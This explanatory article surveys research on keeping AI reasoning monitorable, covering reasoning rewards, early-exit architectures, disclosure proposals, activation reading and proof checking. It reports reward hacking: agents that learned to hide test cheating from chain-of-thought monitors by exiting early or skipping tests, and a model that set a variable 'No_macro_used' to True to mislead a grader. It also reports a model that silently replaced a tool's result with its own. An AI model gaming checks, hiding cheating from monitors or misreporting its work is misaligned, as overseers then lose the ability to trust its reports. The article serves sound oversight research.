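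Suppose a model makes four attempts at a multiple-choice question and answers C on the first. The probability of C is 0.9 given the chain from that attempt and 0.1 given each of the other three chains. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1. If the probability were 0.9 given any of the four chains, the reward would be zero. The researchers cap the reward for the most informative quarter of chains, so training concentrates on the rest.

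A model could earn this reward by inventing a code, such as starting its reasoning with "Well" whenever it is about to answer C. To discourage this, the researchers penalise changes in how the model gets from a given chain of reasoning to an output. The model can change what it writes, but its words have to keep roughly their earlier meaning.

They tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. First they shortened its reasoning with a length penalty that applied only when all its attempts at a question were correct. A language model then graded each chain from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and again on whether a person could follow it. On graduate-level science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new reward recovered part of the loss and kept most of the savings in tokens:

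| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 56% | 80% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 24% | 73% |

On one competition problem, for example, retraining restored a step that the compressed model had skipped. The task was to count the solutions of an equation, which fell into 15 cases. The compressed model assumed that 13 of the cases had ten solutions each, and answered 150. After retraining, it worked through one of those 13 cases separately and found only nine solutions, because the problem excluded the endpoints. It then gave the correct answer, 149.

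The initial loss was small, and the new reward may not have been needed to repair it, because a simpler reward for every token of reasoning did about as well in this experiment. The compressed model had also lost steps it still needed, since its accuracy on competition mathematics had fallen from 78% to 59%. Retraining raised it to 64%. GPT-2 Small is a harder case because, after gradual deletion of the steps, it multiplies correctly without them.

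The formula suggests that the method would have little effect on a question like 47 × 36. If a model answers 1692 whatever it writes first, then p and p̄ are both close to 1, and a chain containing the intermediate products 282 and 1410 gets almost no reward. The method rewards text that distinguishes one possible output from another, and a reliable model has only one output for this question. Training on other questions could still lead the model to write more on questions like this one. On a multiple-choice question about neural networks, the compressed model chose the right option and wrote only that many of the others were false. The retrained model chose the same option but assessed all ten, with reasons for some of them.

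### The danger of rewarding reasoning

Many safety researchers would object to any reward that depends on the chain of thought. The main evidence comes from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a fuller account of the OpenAI experiments in which a coding agent learned to hide its cheating. At first, adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward made the agent more capable, and it cheated no more than an agent trained without the monitor. It learned to hide its cheating only with further training. Developers can't easily tell when this change has happened, so Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model is less capable or costs more to run.

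*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that reasoning can become less revealing even without direct pressure on it, when only the output affects the reward. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Also, each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, and training reinforces both. The paper introduces a countermeasure for each effect, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

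Some grading of chains of thought during training may do little harm. OpenAI scored chains of thought by mistake during reinforcement learning and concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research reviewed the incident in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and the reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

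Anwar and colleagues respond to the objection by leaving monitors out of their reward. Training then gives the model no particular monitor to fool. They tested this on a model with 7 billion weights that had already learned to hide its cheating. It wrote short programs that passed two tests it could see but often failed a third that it couldn't. The last column is for a model that the researchers rewarded only for writing more, until its reasoning was about as long:

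| | Before retraining | After retraining | Rewarded for length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86% | 27% | 64% |
| Programs that really work | 11% | 49% | 27% |
| Cheating the monitor catches | 1% | 37% | 4% |
| Honest programs it flags by mistake | 3% | 4% | 3% |

Length explains very little of the gain here. But most of the improvement came from the model changing its behaviour, not from it admitting to what it had been doing. It wrote different reasoning, from which the original model would also have produced working programs. The monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheating. When the researchers dropped the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught more cheating but wrongly flagged 20% of the honest programs.

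In the first of the two papers, a model was learning to solve mathematics problems in which any negative number earned full marks. A monitor's verdict on the reasoning also counted, so the model learned to write genuine-looking working and then give an incorrect negative answer. It learned to conceal its reasoning in this way less often when a similar reward for informative reasoning was added during training.

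These results weaken the claim that any training on reasoning must corrupt it, but they don't establish that the method is safe for the strongest models. Anwar and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. They also say no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its chain of thought.

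### Leaving less room for unwritten work

Developers could instead limit how much a model can compute before it has to write. They could use a smaller model and have it write out more reasoning, or let a model stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict.

An ordinary transformer runs all its layers for every token, even when the next one is obvious. After "walkie-", it needs very little computation to produce "talk", and it can use the remaining layers to prepare for later tokens. In *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) try to remove this spare capacity. After every fifth layer, they add a small component that gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, it writes its token from the activations it has so far, and the skipped layers add nothing that later tokens could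 use.

Training has two stages. The model first learns where it can stop without changing its predictions, by imitating the original model. Reinforcement learning then encourages it to stop earlier, with the reward

R = task reward − λ × (average layer at which it stops) − β × (drift from the original model)

A developer who wants more of the reasoning in the text can raise λ, at some risk to accuracy.

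The first results are modest. In five training runs on questions about what characters in a story know or believe, Qwen3-4B went from using 98% of its layers per token to about 95%, with some runs reaching 90%. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, though each accuracy check used only 60 questions. The model mostly learned to skip its last layer. With a similar reduction, a 60-layer model would still use 57 layers on average. Nobody has yet tested whether the method makes the chain of thought easier to monitor.

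Even if early exit saved much more computation, the model could still use every layer when a token is hard to predict, so the longest unwritten chain of steps in a single pass would not get shorter. Early exit reduces how often the model has spare capacity, but a model that needed only one or two full-depth passes to settle on a plan could still have them.

*Architectures for increased externalisation of reasoning*, the original proposal from November 2025, argues that developers might adopt the design to save computing power, since each skipped layer reduces the computation needed for a token. Whether they would save money overall depends on how many more tokens the model then writes.

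Outsiders can't judge such choices if companies keep their designs secret. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called on AI companies to do the following:

- Report the approximate opaque serial depth of their most capable models, with outside verification. This would include internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier.
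- Share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests.
- Publish a policy on designs that allow more unwritten reasoning, including what evidence would persuade them that such a design is safe to use.

The verifiers might not need to see the design. Redwood suggests that staff interviews, together with a way for employees to report false statements, could be enough. A company could also give its model's depth as a multiple of a published model's depth.

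Sheffield and colleagues present depth as a complement to measuring monitorability. Their measure doesn't detect when several deep models switch from communicating with one another in text to using activations. Redwood wants companies to disclose such a switch separately.

Companies already publish some relevant measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that they release four: the naturalness of the reasoning text, its faithfulness, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much reading the text improves the monitor's performance. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. Disclosure could warn overseers that a new model needs other safeguards, though it wouldn't restore a missing step.

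### Reading the activations

If a network still computes 282 as a latent step, overseers might be able to recover it from the activations. Probes can recover values that someone has thought of in advance. They can also be more accurate than monitors that read the text. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, monitors saw part of a model's reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether its response would be unsafe. A language model reading the text scored 64%, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, while a probe on the activations scored 71%. After training for informative reasoning, the scores were 75% and 80%.

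Probes can also reveal which written steps a model no longer needs. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* uses them to detect when a model has effectively settled on its answer but keeps writing out reasoning. How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the model at that point could cut the number of tokens by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. Probes therefore help overseers identify which text to distrust, but they also give developers a reason to delete it.

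A probe can detect only what its makers chose to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method they developed at Anthropic. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

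If h is the original list and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between them. The researchers score the result on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Both copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text, which gets them to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the explanations still miss a considerable part of what the activations contain.

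One example comes close to recovering an unwritten intermediate result. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. The researchers checked this with the feature-tracing method they had used on Haiku. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the features for the tool's result did.

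The explanations have also exposed reasoning about how to pass a check. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The model didn't write why, but the explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

### How researchers test a reading

A fluent explanation may be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for independent evidence. In their most direct test, they changed the explanation and observed what the model did. They gave Opus 4.6 background instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the explanation to say that even numbers earned a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference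 to the model's activations at a single token. Opus gave odd numbers much more often after this change than after a random one. The edit only changed the reward to a penalty, so it probably affected something the model used to choose a number.

Such edits don't always work. When Opus was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", a similar edit produced a rhyme about a mouse or a house only roughly half the time.

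Training data can provide a different kind of check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The explanations kept referring to Russian well before the reply began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. The team therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

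The method's main weakness is that its explanations contain invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a particular chronicle that the text doesn't mention. False claims about the text were common and didn't become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens. This is a serious limitation for anyone checking a calculation, who needs to know whether the model computed 282 or 272, because the explanations are least reliable about specific details.

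The two copies could also develop a code that only they can decode, since the reward depends only on reconstruction. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Activation reading provides part of what the missing text did, particularly hints about what a model is responding to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it to form hypotheses and then testing those by other means. Anthropic used activation reading in its pre-release tests of Opus 4.6. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI was not using any comparable method to examine its models' internals in September 2026, though it was investing more in alternatives to reading the chain of thought.

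### Checking the finished work

Sometimes overseers can check a model's result directly, so they don't need its reasoning. The clearest examples are in mathematics. Lean is a computer language for writing theorems and proofs, with a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or a random search found the proof. For 47 × 36 = 1692, Lean can do the calculation itself, without the model's partial products.

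In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. It has since withdrawn three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what such code does and doesn't establish.

Someone still has to confirm that Lean checked the right theorem. In a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. The corollary is an impressive result, but checking it in Lean doesn't verify the proof of the conjecture.

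The checker can have faults too. Lean has had at least one bug of a kind that could let it accept a false proof, and a model under pressure to produce accepted proofs might find another. Xena concludes that Lean code is important evidence, but that people should run some tests first if an AI wrote it. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet run these tests systematically. The tests examine the code and the theorem, so people can run them however little of its reasoning the model writes down.

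Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Programmers rely on unit tests, which cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a model can pass them without doing the job. In Baker and colleagues' study, an agent learned to exit before all the tests had run, and to raise an error that made the testing program skip them. The researchers compared a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs with one that could also read its chain of thought:

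| Trick | Caught from actions and outputs | Caught with the chain of thought as well |
|---|---|---|
| Exiting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |

Both tricks were visible in the code, and a simple text search could find them once people knew what to look for. Before then, the reasoning helped the monitor recognise them as cheating.

### What a correct result leaves out

A result can pass every check and still mislead the user about where it came from. Opus's answer of 491 was correct, and anyone with a calculator could confirm it. But the user had asked for the tool's result, and Opus didn't say that the tool had returned something different. A user who saw only the answer would never learn that the tool was faulty.

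Influences on a judgement are even harder to see in the result. A model that gives too much weight to patients' own opinions may diagnose one patient correctly and the next one wrongly. Intervention tests can find such an influence without a chain of thought, but only if someone already suspects it. A written reasoning step can reveal an influence that nobody thought to test for.

The reason for an action may also matter more than the action. A reviewer of Mythos Preview's work could find the macro and see that the variable "No_macro_used" was inaccurate. But they couldn't tell from the code alone whether the model had copied the line from a template or added it to mislead the grader. A developer could fix a bad template in minutes, but an attempt to mislead would be a reason to re-examine the training and everything else the model had reported about its own work.
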